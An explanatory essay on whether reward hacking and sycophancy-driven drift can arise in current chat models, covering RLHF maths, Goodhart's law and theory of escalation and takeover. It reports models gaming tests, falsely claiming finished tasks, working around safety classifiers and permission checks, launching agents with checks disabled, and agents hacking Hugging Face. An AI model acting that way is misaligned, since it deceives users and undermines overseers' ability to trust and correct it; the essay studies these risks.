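# Whether Misaligned Optimisation Drift Can Arise in Current AI Systems Without Superintelligence

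## The question and the background it needs

Optimisation drift is a shift in an AI system's behaviour, over rounds of training or selection, towards whatever raises a measured score and away from what its designers wanted the score to measure. The behaviour is misaligned when it goes against what the developer intended, or what the user would want on reflection. The systems considered here are chat models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Their developers can't directly measure whether an answer helped someone, so they measure things that usually accompany a helpful answer, such as whether a paid rater preferred it to another answer, whether a user clicked the thumbs-up button, or whether the code passed its tests. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

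Almost everyone accepts that proxies are imperfect. People disagree about how far optimising for them can turn a model against the people it serves, and about whether the worst outcomes require superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was not superintelligent because it could only play Go. An AI could fall well short of superintelligence and still surpass people at the few skills that matter for escaping control, such as breaking into computers or persuading people.

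### The story in its plainest form

One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a simple version of the worry. Models that keep users talking earn higher ratings, the writer argues, so over millions of training rounds "maximize total usage time" becomes an implicit goal, whatever the company intends. In this scenario, the model pursues usage even when that harms people. It draws conversations out, encourages dependence and gets better at manipulation, though each step looks reasonable on its own. Optimising for usage eventually favours AI systems over people, because a person manages about 100 words a minute and has to sleep, while AI systems talking to one another could exchange millions of words a second, around the clock, in thousands of parallel conversations. Human needs then compete with computing for the same resources, and in the worst case the AI consumes the Earth's resources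 to generate more "usage".

The writer holds that misaligned optimisation drift could develop as current AI systems grow more sophisticated, even without superintelligence. This is one author's proposal, and no experiment has tested it. The writer asked readers whether the mechanism was technically plausible and how likely usage-maximisation was to emerge as a stable goal.

The story is still useful because its steps need very different kinds of support. The claim that training rewards usage is a factual one about how companies build models. The claim that a model comes to pursue usage is about what it has learned. The claim that it could take resources from people is about its abilities, and also assumes that a measure of human use would count machine-generated messages.

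### From raw text to a chat model

Developers build a chat model in stages, and the first, pretraining, does not involve user approval. In this stage the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early predictions are close to random. Training gradually adjusts its weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output, until likely continuations such as "right" or "around" receive the highest probabilities. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including flattery and sales patter, but it is not yet a good assistant.

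Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer trains the model to imitate a broad set of good answers, some written by people and some by existing models. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does it. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update to the weights makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The signals include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Anthropic publishes less about its training. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the models go through substantial further training after pretraining, and paid workers contribute by choosing between responses.

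Where do the scores come from? Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, distinguish human feedback, AI feedback and automatic checks. With human feedback, raters choose between pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each response a number. If response A gets the number a and response B gets b, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

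1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

so a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. RL then pushes the chat model to maximise

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β is a number that the developer picks. A large β keeps the model close to how it wrote before. A small one lets it go further in search of points.

AI feedback replaces the human raters with another model, and the trained model can learn to exploit that model's blind spots. Automatic checks, such as unit tests for code, are narrow, though they look more objective. Wang and colleagues point out that a program that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same score as a genuine derivation.

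The weighting of the signals matters as much as their content. In a made-up example, a careful grader scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while user clicks favour the flattering one by 0.5. If user clicks carry 20% of the total weight, the frank answer still has the advantage (0.16 against 0.10). At 30%, the flattering answer has a slight advantage (0.15 against 0.14), and training starts to favour flattery without anyone having decided that it should.

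### Where users come in

User reactions reach the model by two routes, one of which is the reward signal. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days because it flattered people.

The other route is the choice between candidate models. Once OpenAI has a version that looks promising, it runs an A/B test, trying the version on a small number of users and comparing thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The test doesn't change any weights, but it helps decide which weights the public gets, so over many releases it also exerts optimisation pressure. This pressure is much coarser than that from RL, because a choice between two candidates carries at most one bit of information, while RL uses a score for each of many responses.

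The difference matters to the forum writer's story because a thumbs-up rates one answer, while session length and daily return measure engagement, or how much and how often people use a product. In OpenAI's 2025 account, usage patterns are part of how the company tests candidates, but they are not among the reward signals it names. Ordinary training would reward time spent only if people gave higher ratings to answers that keep them talking. The forum writer assumes, perhaps correctly, that they do.

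Both companies still collect this kind of feedback. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, clicking either thumb can send the whole conversation into training, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* also lists training among the uses of thumbs feedback, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists the feedback buttons as a source of user data. It is harder to establish how the companies use the data. A conversation can enter training as text to imitate, as a prompt to practise on or as a score, and the pressure to please is most direct when it enters as a score. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that the company may train the model on interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but does not specify in which of these three ways.

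In their published documents, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants a model that maximises usage. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's public rules for model behaviour, restates a commitment to optimise for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent of those rules, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. So a model that fosters dependence against a person's interest is misaligned by its makers' own standard. The forum writer would reply that the companies' intentions don't matter if the training signal rewards something else.

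### What researchers call it

"Optimisation drift" is not a settled technical term. The most common related term is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a well-known case from 2016, in which OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game that also awarded points for hitting targets. The AI found a spot where it could repeatedly hit the same three targets. It crashed into other boats, set its own boat on fire and never finished the race, but it scored more points than it would have by racing.

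Such cases illustrate Goodhart's law, the observation that a number which tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people optimise for it. In 1902, for example, French officials in Hanoi offered a bounty for each rat tail, and residents cut off the tails and let the rats go. In conversation, the same problem appears as sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests. A model might call a hopeless business plan brilliant because raters tend to like good news. Wang and colleagues class sycophancy as the most superficial kind of reward hacking, along with padding answers because raters mistook length for quality.

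They also put the idea in symbols. Let r be the true value of response y to prompt x, which nobody can observe directly, and p the proxy score. The proxy gap is

Δ(x, y) = r(x, y) − p(x, y)

There is almost always some gap between the proxy p and the value r, and it usually does little harm. Reward hacking begins when training shifts the model towards responses that raise p while r falls. Early in training, the two usually rise together. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual responses that the evaluator had few examples of, where p can stop tracking r. A proxy that has worked well so far may therefore fail under stronger optimisation.

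The gap between a proxy and the goal it stands for can widen without any bad intent. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), which reviews this literature, treats the widening as a property of the proxy. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, whose work it cites, split Goodhart's law into variants. In the mildest, picking the highest scorers also picks the luckiest, as with any noisy exam. In the adversarial variant, an agent with its own aims exploits the measure.

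The terms specification gaming, reward gaming and reward overoptimisation overlap heavily with reward hacking. Reward tampering is narrower and means interfering with the scoring channel itself, for instance by rewriting the tests that grade the code. Goal misgeneralisation is a different problem. The model pursues an unintended objective even though the training feedback was correct (*Proof-of-Use*, 2025), so repairing the proxy would not fix it.

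### Behaviour, goals and power

Much of the disagreement comes from treating claims that need different evidence as if they were one claim. The easiest claim to check is that a model's behaviour has drifted, because researchers can count how often it endorses something false before and after an update. A system needs very little ability to drift in this way. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how social media systems, set to maximise the time people spend on a platform, often select enraging and addictive content. Such a system does not have to understand outrage or know that it is a recommendation system.

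A learned goal is an outcome that a model pursues across different situations, adjusting its means to reach it. For example, a model might flatter users out of habit, or because it has learned to keep people talking. The difference would show with a user who hates flattery and leaves on hearing any. The model with the habit would flatter anyway and lose the user, while the model with the goal would turn blunt or start an argument. The two models could have looked identical throughout training. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

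Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI's habit might become a goal much as money does for people who first want it for what it buys and end up wanting it for itself. The AI might come to seek conditions that regularly accompanied reward. They call this the most speculative part of their paper. A model might also aim at the score directly, and developers look for signs of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model considers, in its written reasoning, how it will be graded or monitored. But a model that thinks about the grader during one task does not necessarily pursue reward everywhere.

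Hendrycks and colleagues observe that an unintended goal need not be a problem as long as people can prevent the harmful actions it leads to. The model would need the power to keep its developers from noticing the fault, or from retraining it or switching it off once they had noticed. Each of these steps has a capability threshold, a level of ability below which the model cannot carry it out, and also depends on what access people have given the model.

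The answer can differ for each claim. A model may flatter millions of people without having a goal that leads it to do so. It may also have a goal and still be easy to replace. People could even lose control to systems that have no goals, by handing so much over to them that they can no longer take it back.

Some people think misaligned drift is already here and already harmful, because exploiting what people click on takes no advanced ability. Others regard the known cases as correctable faults, much as OpenAI classes behaviour that training has taught by accident as a serious bug. Those who expect catastrophe later give two accounts of it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that highly capable AI could learn misaligned goals and seek power to pursue them. Theorists of gradual disempowerment fear that humans will slowly lose influence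 as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government.

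## The view that drift is already here and needs no advanced ability

People who think drift has already begun need only assume that a model sometimes gives a bad reply, that a proxy scores the bad reply slightly too high, and that training makes high-scoring replies more common. These conditions could hold for even a very weak chat model, and they don't require the model to want anything.

### How training reweights replies

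RL, as described above, pushes a model to maximise its average score minus β times its distance from the starting model. If training finds the best possible balance between the two, the result has an exact form:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(proxy score / β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short derivation. Distance here means the average, over the new model's replies, of log(new probability / old probability). Shifting a little probability towards a reply gains that reply's score, minus β times this logarithm and minus a constant that is the same for every reply. At the best balance no further shift helps, so score − β × log(new / old) must be equal for all replies, and solving for the new probability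 gives the formula. Physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

In an invented example that illustrates the formula, a lonely user asks a chat model whether to skip dinner with friends and keep chatting. A candid reply encourages the user to go. An agreeable reply backs whatever the user seems to prefer, and a dependence-fostering reply hints that the chat is better company than the friends. The starting model gives these replies 70%, 25% and 5% of the time. Their proxy scores are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, because people enjoy flattery, while their true values to the user are +1, 0 and −2. As before, a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

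| Optimisation | Candid | Agreeable | Dependence-fostering | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| β = 0.5 | 64% | 28% | 8% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| β = 0.1 | 29% | 29% | 42% | 0.75 | −0.55 |
| β = 0.05 | 3% | 8% | 89% | 0.87 | −1.74 |

The dependence-fostering reply scores only 0.3 points higher than the candid one on the proxy, but training multiplies the odds of the worse reply against the better one by exp(0.3 / β). That factor is about 1.8 when β is 0.5, 20 when β is 0.1 and 403 when β is 0.05. The candid reply was 14 times as common at the start, but a factor of 403 makes the dependence-fostering reply about 29 times as common as the candid one. The calculation doesn't assume that the model has a plan or goal. A developer watching only the proxy would see steady progress throughout.

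The example's proxy ranks the three replies in exactly the wrong order, so true value falls from the first step. This is unrealistic, because real proxies also penalise plainly useless replies. Suppose 30% of the starting model's replies are gibberish, with a proxy score of 0.1 and a true value of −1, and the original three share the remaining 70% in the same proportions as before. Average true value then starts at 0.12 and rises to 0.29 at β = 0.5, because training removes gibberish faster than it adds flattery. At β = 0.1 the gibberish is almost gone and average true value has fallen to −0.55. A developer who checked after the mild training at β = 0.5 would have found a real improvement and might reasonably have trained the model further.

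Under the formula, a reply that had zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards, so ideal training of this kind amplifies manipulative replies that the model could already give but does not create new ones. This is a weak safeguard for a model whose pretraining text contains plenty of manipulation. Actual training only approximates the ideal solution, and its errors could reduce the amplification or make it worse.

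### How often the score favours the wrong reply

The example assumes that the proxy prefers the worse reply. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested how often that is true for flattery. RLHF is RL with a reward model trained on human choices. They first prove a general rule for the direction of drift, which under weak optimisation reduces to:

change in a behaviour ≈ covariance(behaviour, proxy score) / β

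Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. The relevant covariance is across the replies that the starting model already gives. In the three-reply example, the covariance between true value and proxy score is −0.054, so true value drops as soon as training begins. Adding the gibberish raises the covariance to +0.14, so true value rises at first.

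For a yes-or-no behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief, the size of the change also scales with p × (1 − p), where p is the model's initial probability of endorsing the belief. That product is 0.25 for a model that endorses it half the time and about 0.01 for one that does so 1% of the time. A model that rarely endorses the belief therefore changes little under weak optimisation pressure. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong pressure, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can outweigh all the ordinary ones and reverse the direction of change.

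They then took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 128 replies, telling the model to endorse the mistake in half of them and correct it in the other half. Publicly available reward models scored the replies. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

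To test whether this gap predicts behaviour, the researchers had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling). Picking from a larger batch produced more sycophancy on prompts where the reward model gave agreement higher scores, and less on the others. In the invented example, with no change to the model's weights, picking the best of 4 replies would raise the share of dependence-fostering replies from 5% to 19%, the best of 16 would raise it to 56% and the best of 64 to 96%.

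The finding supports the pessimists less than readers might conclude from the headline number. On most prompts, the same optimisation pressure made the model more truthful. The reward models were also public, and OpenAI and Anthropic may use better ones. Still, a developer that averages truthfulness over all prompts could see it improve while the model became more sycophantic with a large minority of mistaken users.

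Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to the people who make the comparisons. A rater may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's misconception. The researchers conjecture, but didn't test, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, since someone who believes a falsehood will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. If they are right, a thumbs-up button is a riskier source of reward than a hired rater reading a stranger's conversation, because users who click it are judging answers to their own questions.

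### Why an incomplete proxy eventually fails

A developer could try to subtract a specific fault like flattery from the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a reason to expect that something else would then go wrong in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their mathematical model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine a proxy that covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so the machine can't raise every attribute indefinitely.

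"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A machine that maximises only revenue and engagement quality pushes both to about 7.1 and leaves diversity and well-being at zero, so the total falls to about 14. Diversity ends up at zero only because it uses up attention that could go to revenue.

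Under the general theorem's conditions, a machine that keeps optimising any incomplete proxy, by any method, eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off than at the start if nobody changes the proxy. The person must value every attribute, and the attributes must compete for resources. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state of the world that is impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the last and takes at least as many resources to produce. At least one attribute missing from the proxy must also be able to fall low enough to do serious harm.

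Those last assumptions don't hold for chat models. OpenAI and Anthropic stop training after a while and revise their reward signals between releases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the disaster can be avoided. If the machine leaves every unlisted attribute unchanged, gains in the proxy are real gains. A person can also make progress by regularly updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time, provided that the machine changes the world slowly relative to the updates and sacrifices an unlisted attribute only when doing so helps a listed one. Without that last condition, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch the machine off immediately.

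How reassuring this is depends on what developers can see. The person in the proof observes the whole state of the world at each check, including everything the proxy leaves out, but a company that tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, test scores and usage doesn't observe whether its users are losing touch with their friends. Regular updates protect the attributes that someone measures, or that users complain about enough for the company to notice.

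Recommender systems are the historical precedent for this view. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell hold that ranking by engagement has also contributed to clickbait, misinformation and polarisation. Recommendations can also change the viewing habits of the users who score them, and those changed habits become the next round of training data. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, expect this feedback to intensify as AI systems gain influence, but they leave it out of their main argument because research on it is still at an early stage.

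That main argument begins with two kinds of error. The first is that a trained model never fully achieves its objective, because the model and data are finite and training stops before reaching the optimum. The second is the gap between the proxy and the true goal, and the question is what happens to that gap when optimisation becomes very strong.

The answer depends on how common extreme values are in both the quality of replies and the grader's errors. Statisticians say a distribution has a heavier tail when extreme values are more common. Suppose a system picks the highest-scoring reply out of a million. The winner will be brilliant if replies are occasionally brilliant and the grader is never wildly wrong. If brilliance is rare and wild grading mistakes are common, the winner will be the reply that the grader overrated most. Maier and colleagues draw on recent proofs by El-Mhamdi, Hoang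 and Majka, who distinguish three cases. When true quality has the heavier tail, further optimisation still helps, and Goodhart's law is benign. As extreme errors become more common relative to extreme quality, optimisation stops helping and eventually does harm. In the worst case, true quality falls without limit.

Nobody can write down the true goal mathematically, so developers can't measure the tail of the error or predict where the turning point lies. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need to limit optimisation in a principled way, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting model size. They regard the harmful case as a plausible default for general-purpose AI because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that a proxy ignores.

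"Plausible default" is a judgement here. The proofs cover particular families of distributions, and not knowing how heavy a tail is gives no reason to think it is heavy. The proofs describe what happens as optimisation grows without bound, whereas the penalty β keeps it finite. In the three-reply example, the user still gets 0.47 of value at β = 0.5. Even if nobody can locate the turning point beforehand, it may be easy to notice afterwards, when users complain or a different test shows a decline, though this is much less true of harms that take months to appear. The theory therefore strongly supports the claim that drift needs no goal and no great intelligence, but gives much weaker support to the claim that today's training has already passed the turning point.

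### What Ryan Greenblatt reports

People who hold this view often point to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for evidence about actual models. In April 2026, he published *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an account of working with frontier models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The models oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks, they often cheated without making this clear. These problems were worst when the results were hard to check.

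Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change a program so it could do other work while waiting for slow operations. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they ran the unchanged code. In its summary, the model called the result an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. In another case, a script for setting up new computers failed with error messages, but the model reported that the job was done. In a third case, several AI agents worked in parallel to raise a numerical score, and one cheated blatantly. The model that merged their work did not point this out, and Greenblatt wasted time tuning the combined result.

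On some kinds of task the models cheated well over half the time, though Greenblatt is unsure how widely that rate applies. Having a second AI review the work helped, especially when it was told to look for a specific kind of cheating, but the first model's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that nothing was wrong. Where the problems were worst, Greenblatt's prompts and reviews, tailored to the fault, solved about 80% of one aspect and about 50% of another.

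Greenblatt suspects the cause is how developers grade difficult tasks during RL. A model that skips the hard part without saying so may score better than one that tries and visibly fails. The reweighting formula applies here too, with an honest "I didn't finish" in place of the candid reply. This explanation fits the pattern he describes, in which the parts a model skips tend to be hard to check by program. But he infers it from behaviour, and the post includes no experiment that varies only the training.

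He calls the tendency apparent-success-seeking, and thinks it comes mostly from a jumble of habits that scored well in training. He doesn't think it reflects "coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage". When he asked a model directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not, which supports his view because a model determined to hide its failures would have had every reason to lie. However, the model could evidently tell that it had fallen short and had not said so until asked.

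Some of the failures may come from lack of ability. Opus 4.5 often wrapped up just before it ran out of context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Opus 4.6 has a window five times as large and left far fewer tasks badly incomplete, which Greenblatt attributes mostly to the larger window. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who replied to the post, distinguishes an AI that doesn't try very hard from one that tries and makes innocent mistakes. Dai suspects that the innocent mistakes may be the more serious safety problem, because people notice when an AI slacks on easy tasks, but a model that seems well aligned might produce wrong solutions to hard problems that look right to everyone, including the model.

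The evidence is one expert's experience and other users' impressions, and the expert, Greenblatt, acknowledges that his experience is unusual. He gives models tasks near the limit of their ability and lets groups of agents run for a long time without supervision. He expects far fewer problems when a programmer works closely with a model on ordinary code. His account is good evidence that the behaviour occurs in deployed models, but poor evidence of how often a typical user meets it. Others also disagree about how common it is. In a forum discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one commenter sides with Greenblatt and says that models reward hack fairly regularly in everyday coding. The commenter also objects that the author relies too heavily on personal experience that suggests otherwise.

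Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that, within a year, the problem would be greatly reduced or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely eliminated. Both figures assume tasks that are as hard for the future models as his tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and about as hard to check. He thinks similar misalignment will very likely persist on tasks where even human experts often disagree about what a good answer looks like. Much AI safety research is work of that kind, so he worries about handing it over to AI. This concern is separate from the argument that stronger versions of the tendency could lead to an AI takeover.

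### What newer models do

The year runs out in April 2027, and the evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in the same month as the post. In its risk report, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned to date but acknowledged that it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. Greenblatt, who had only public documents, guessed that it was somewhat but not hugely better behaved than its predecessors. He noted that it still reward hacked about 20% of the time on impossible tasks, even when clearly instructed not to.

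Later Claude models are much less prone to hiding bad work. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the model is much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. Claude Fable 5, which followed in June 2026, wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases in one of Anthropic's tests, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6 (Digital Applied, 2026). Such large improvements are hard to reconcile with the idea that optimisation must make models steadily worse, and fit better with the idea that developers can reduce this fault once they measure it.

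Other observations point the other way. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's review of 886 real sessions in which its staff used Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. The review identified six recurring kinds of failure, and the model sometimes presented guesses as facts or skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment.

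A lower failure rate on a fixed test can't settle Greenblatt's forecast, because he expects problems to appear at the limit of what a model can do, and that limit changes between models. A test that strained Sonnet 4.6 may be easy for Fable 5. Developers may also improve the measured behaviour more than the behaviour they care about, which would be Goodhart's law applied to alignment tests. Anthropic observed that Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, though this appeared to have only modest effects on its behaviour.

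Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, contains both kinds of evidence. The new model was less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. In rare cases during internal use, it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few others, it launched other agents with permission checks switched off. Together these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and was not pursuing a goal of its own.

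## The view that these are correctable faults and not the start of a pathway

Some people take a more optimistic view of drift. They expect developers to find and fix flattery and sloppy work as they fix other software faults, and they see no reason why either should grow into a bid for control. Anthropic's judgement that its model broke rules to finish the user's task, rather than for some purpose of its own, fits this view.

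Some people who hold this view reject the language of misalignment altogether. In July 2026 news broke that AI agents under test at OpenAI had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One expert told Scientific American that the agent had "not gone rogue" and had simply cheated at its task. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later described the agents as a series of "secret AI civilizations". In *Dwarkesh Patel's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus endorses a rebuttal by the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Seth agrees that the agents did bad things and that testing must improve, but he objects to Patel's wording. These objections are about motive more than behaviour. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack another company, so the break-in was misaligned behaviour whatever went on inside the model.

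Others accept the word "misalignment" but deny that the behaviour escalates. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count a chatbot's toxic replies as everyday misalignment, but they call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. The asteroid YR4 posed a speculative risk in this sense. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it was on course. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative, because it depends on events that haven't happened yet.

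### Reward strengthens whatever produced it

In the simplest form of RL, each reply changes the model's weights by

step size × (reward − average reward) × (direction that makes this reply more likely)

The reward is only a multiplier in the training formula, applied after the model has finished the reply. A high reward strengthens the internal processing that led to the reply and a low one weakens it, but nothing in the formula gives the model the goal of getting a high reward.

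Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made this point in a 2022 essay called *Reward is not the optimization target*. His argument can be applied to usage. Suppose a chat model ends a reply with a question, the user stays to answer it, and the developer rewards the longer session. Training strengthens whatever produced the question. That might be a calculation about how to keep the person online, but it could equally be a habit of ending on a question or an interest in the topic. Only the calculation amounts to pursuing usage, and the model can earn the reward without it.

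Turner argues that selecting models for high reward need not produce models that aim for reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that reliably comes with reward. If clear explanations always score well, training favours a model that aims for clear explanations as much as one that aims for the score. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people organise their lives around having as many descendants as possible.

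In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner distinguishes models that cheat on a task from models that care about reward for its own sake. A coding model that writes the expected test answers straight into its program has found an unintended way to do the task. A model that cared about reward for its own sake would choose a higher score over a finished task. Turner thinks almost all known cases are of the first kind, and notes that Claude almost never rewrote its own reward function when Anthropic gave it the chance.

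Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce it. He had assumed that a model would have no knowledge of reward early in RL, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But before RL starts, language models are trained on a lot of text about reward and about AIs that pursue it. Turner says a published experiment would prove him wrong if it showed a model tampering with its reward, instead of completing the task, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without anyone having trained it to do so.

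The best reply to Turner's argument is that drift doesn't require a model to have reward as its goal, as the reweighting formula shows. Cheating by deployed coding models is evidence that such drift happens in practice.

One commenter on Turner's post goes further, suggesting that OpenAI's o3 model does "want" to solve the task, in a weak sense, but that its understanding of the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. Another sees little practical difference between such a model and one that truly seeks reward. This is conjecture from behaviour, and, as Turner points out, different motives can produce identical behaviour. There is also an unresolved technical dispute over whether RL algorithms make reward the target. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued against Turner that a broad range of them do.

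Turner's argument seriously weakens the forum writer's story, which moves directly from "training rewards usage" to "usage becomes an implicit goal". That step needs its own evidence. However, Turner's argument is not evidence that behaviour won't drift.

### Whether other signals can hold usage in check

Even if usage did enter the reward, it would be only one signal among several. A reply that keeps someone talking by telling them something false should lose more on correctness than it gains on approval. The penalty β also limits how far training can change the model.

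But adding several signals together produces another single score, which can also mislead. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true value. This is much harder to achieve than it sounds. Suppose a user asks for financial advice, and a brilliant answer is worth 10 to them, a dull but safe one 9 and a ruinous one 0. The combined score gives these answers 10, 5 and 4, so it ranks all three correctly. But a model that is brilliant half the time and ruinous the other half averages 7 on the combined score, while a model that always gives the safe answer gets 5. The first model's answers are worth only 5 to the user on average, and the second's are worth 9, so choosing the model with the higher score leaves the user worse off on average.

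| Model | Average combined score | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 5 | 9 |
| Half brilliant, half ruinous | 7 | 5 |

Training on the combined score would favour the gambler because the score penalises ruin too little, even though it never ranks a worse answer above a better one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a model can mix its behaviours in any proportion, a proxy is unhackable only in two trivial cases, when it ranks every mix exactly as the true value does or when one of the two rates all behaviour as equally good. Useful exceptions exist when the model has only a fixed, finite list of ways to behave. The theorem rules out a general guarantee against harmful mixes, but it leaves open how likely training is to find one, so it can still be reasonable to hope that training won't.

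Usage raises a further difficulty because it often accompanies helpfulness. People tend to return to a product that works, and a developer may start to reward their return as if it were the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. In their simple example, even a slight confusion of the two leads to severe misalignment.

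Developers can do better than adding signals up by requiring a new version to pass a flattery test before anyone looks at its usage figures. High usage then can't make up for failing the test. This protects users only against faults the developer has thought to test for, and the test is itself a proxy.

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update is direct evidence that a leading company can get the balance of training signals wrong, but OpenAI quickly withdrew it, which supports the view that such faults are correctable. It is unknown whether smaller errors of the same kind remain unnoticed in other models.

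### Whether customers force firms to fix the faults

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to do much to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth buying. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo reportedly has a strong safety culture, and it leads the industry in safety outcomes. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse outcomes, and was about to shut down when they wrote the essay. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor treat safety as a cause of commercial success, not just something that accompanies it.

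Four companies are a small sample, and the essay leaves the outcome of the fourth, Tesla, open. Regulation also played a part alongside the market. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves attribute much of Cruise's decline to the loss of its licence, which was a regulator's decision, and they want safety regulation to fill the gaps that the market leaves.

Chat companies have commercial reasons to limit flattery. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that no AI company wants its main product to generate bad publicity. The reviewer describes OpenAI as adjusting ChatGPT's sycophancy up and down so that customers love the product without coming to believe they are geniuses. Anthropic's progress in reducing dishonest code summaries also fits the commercial argument, because programmers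 pay for the product and eventually find out if the code doesn't work.

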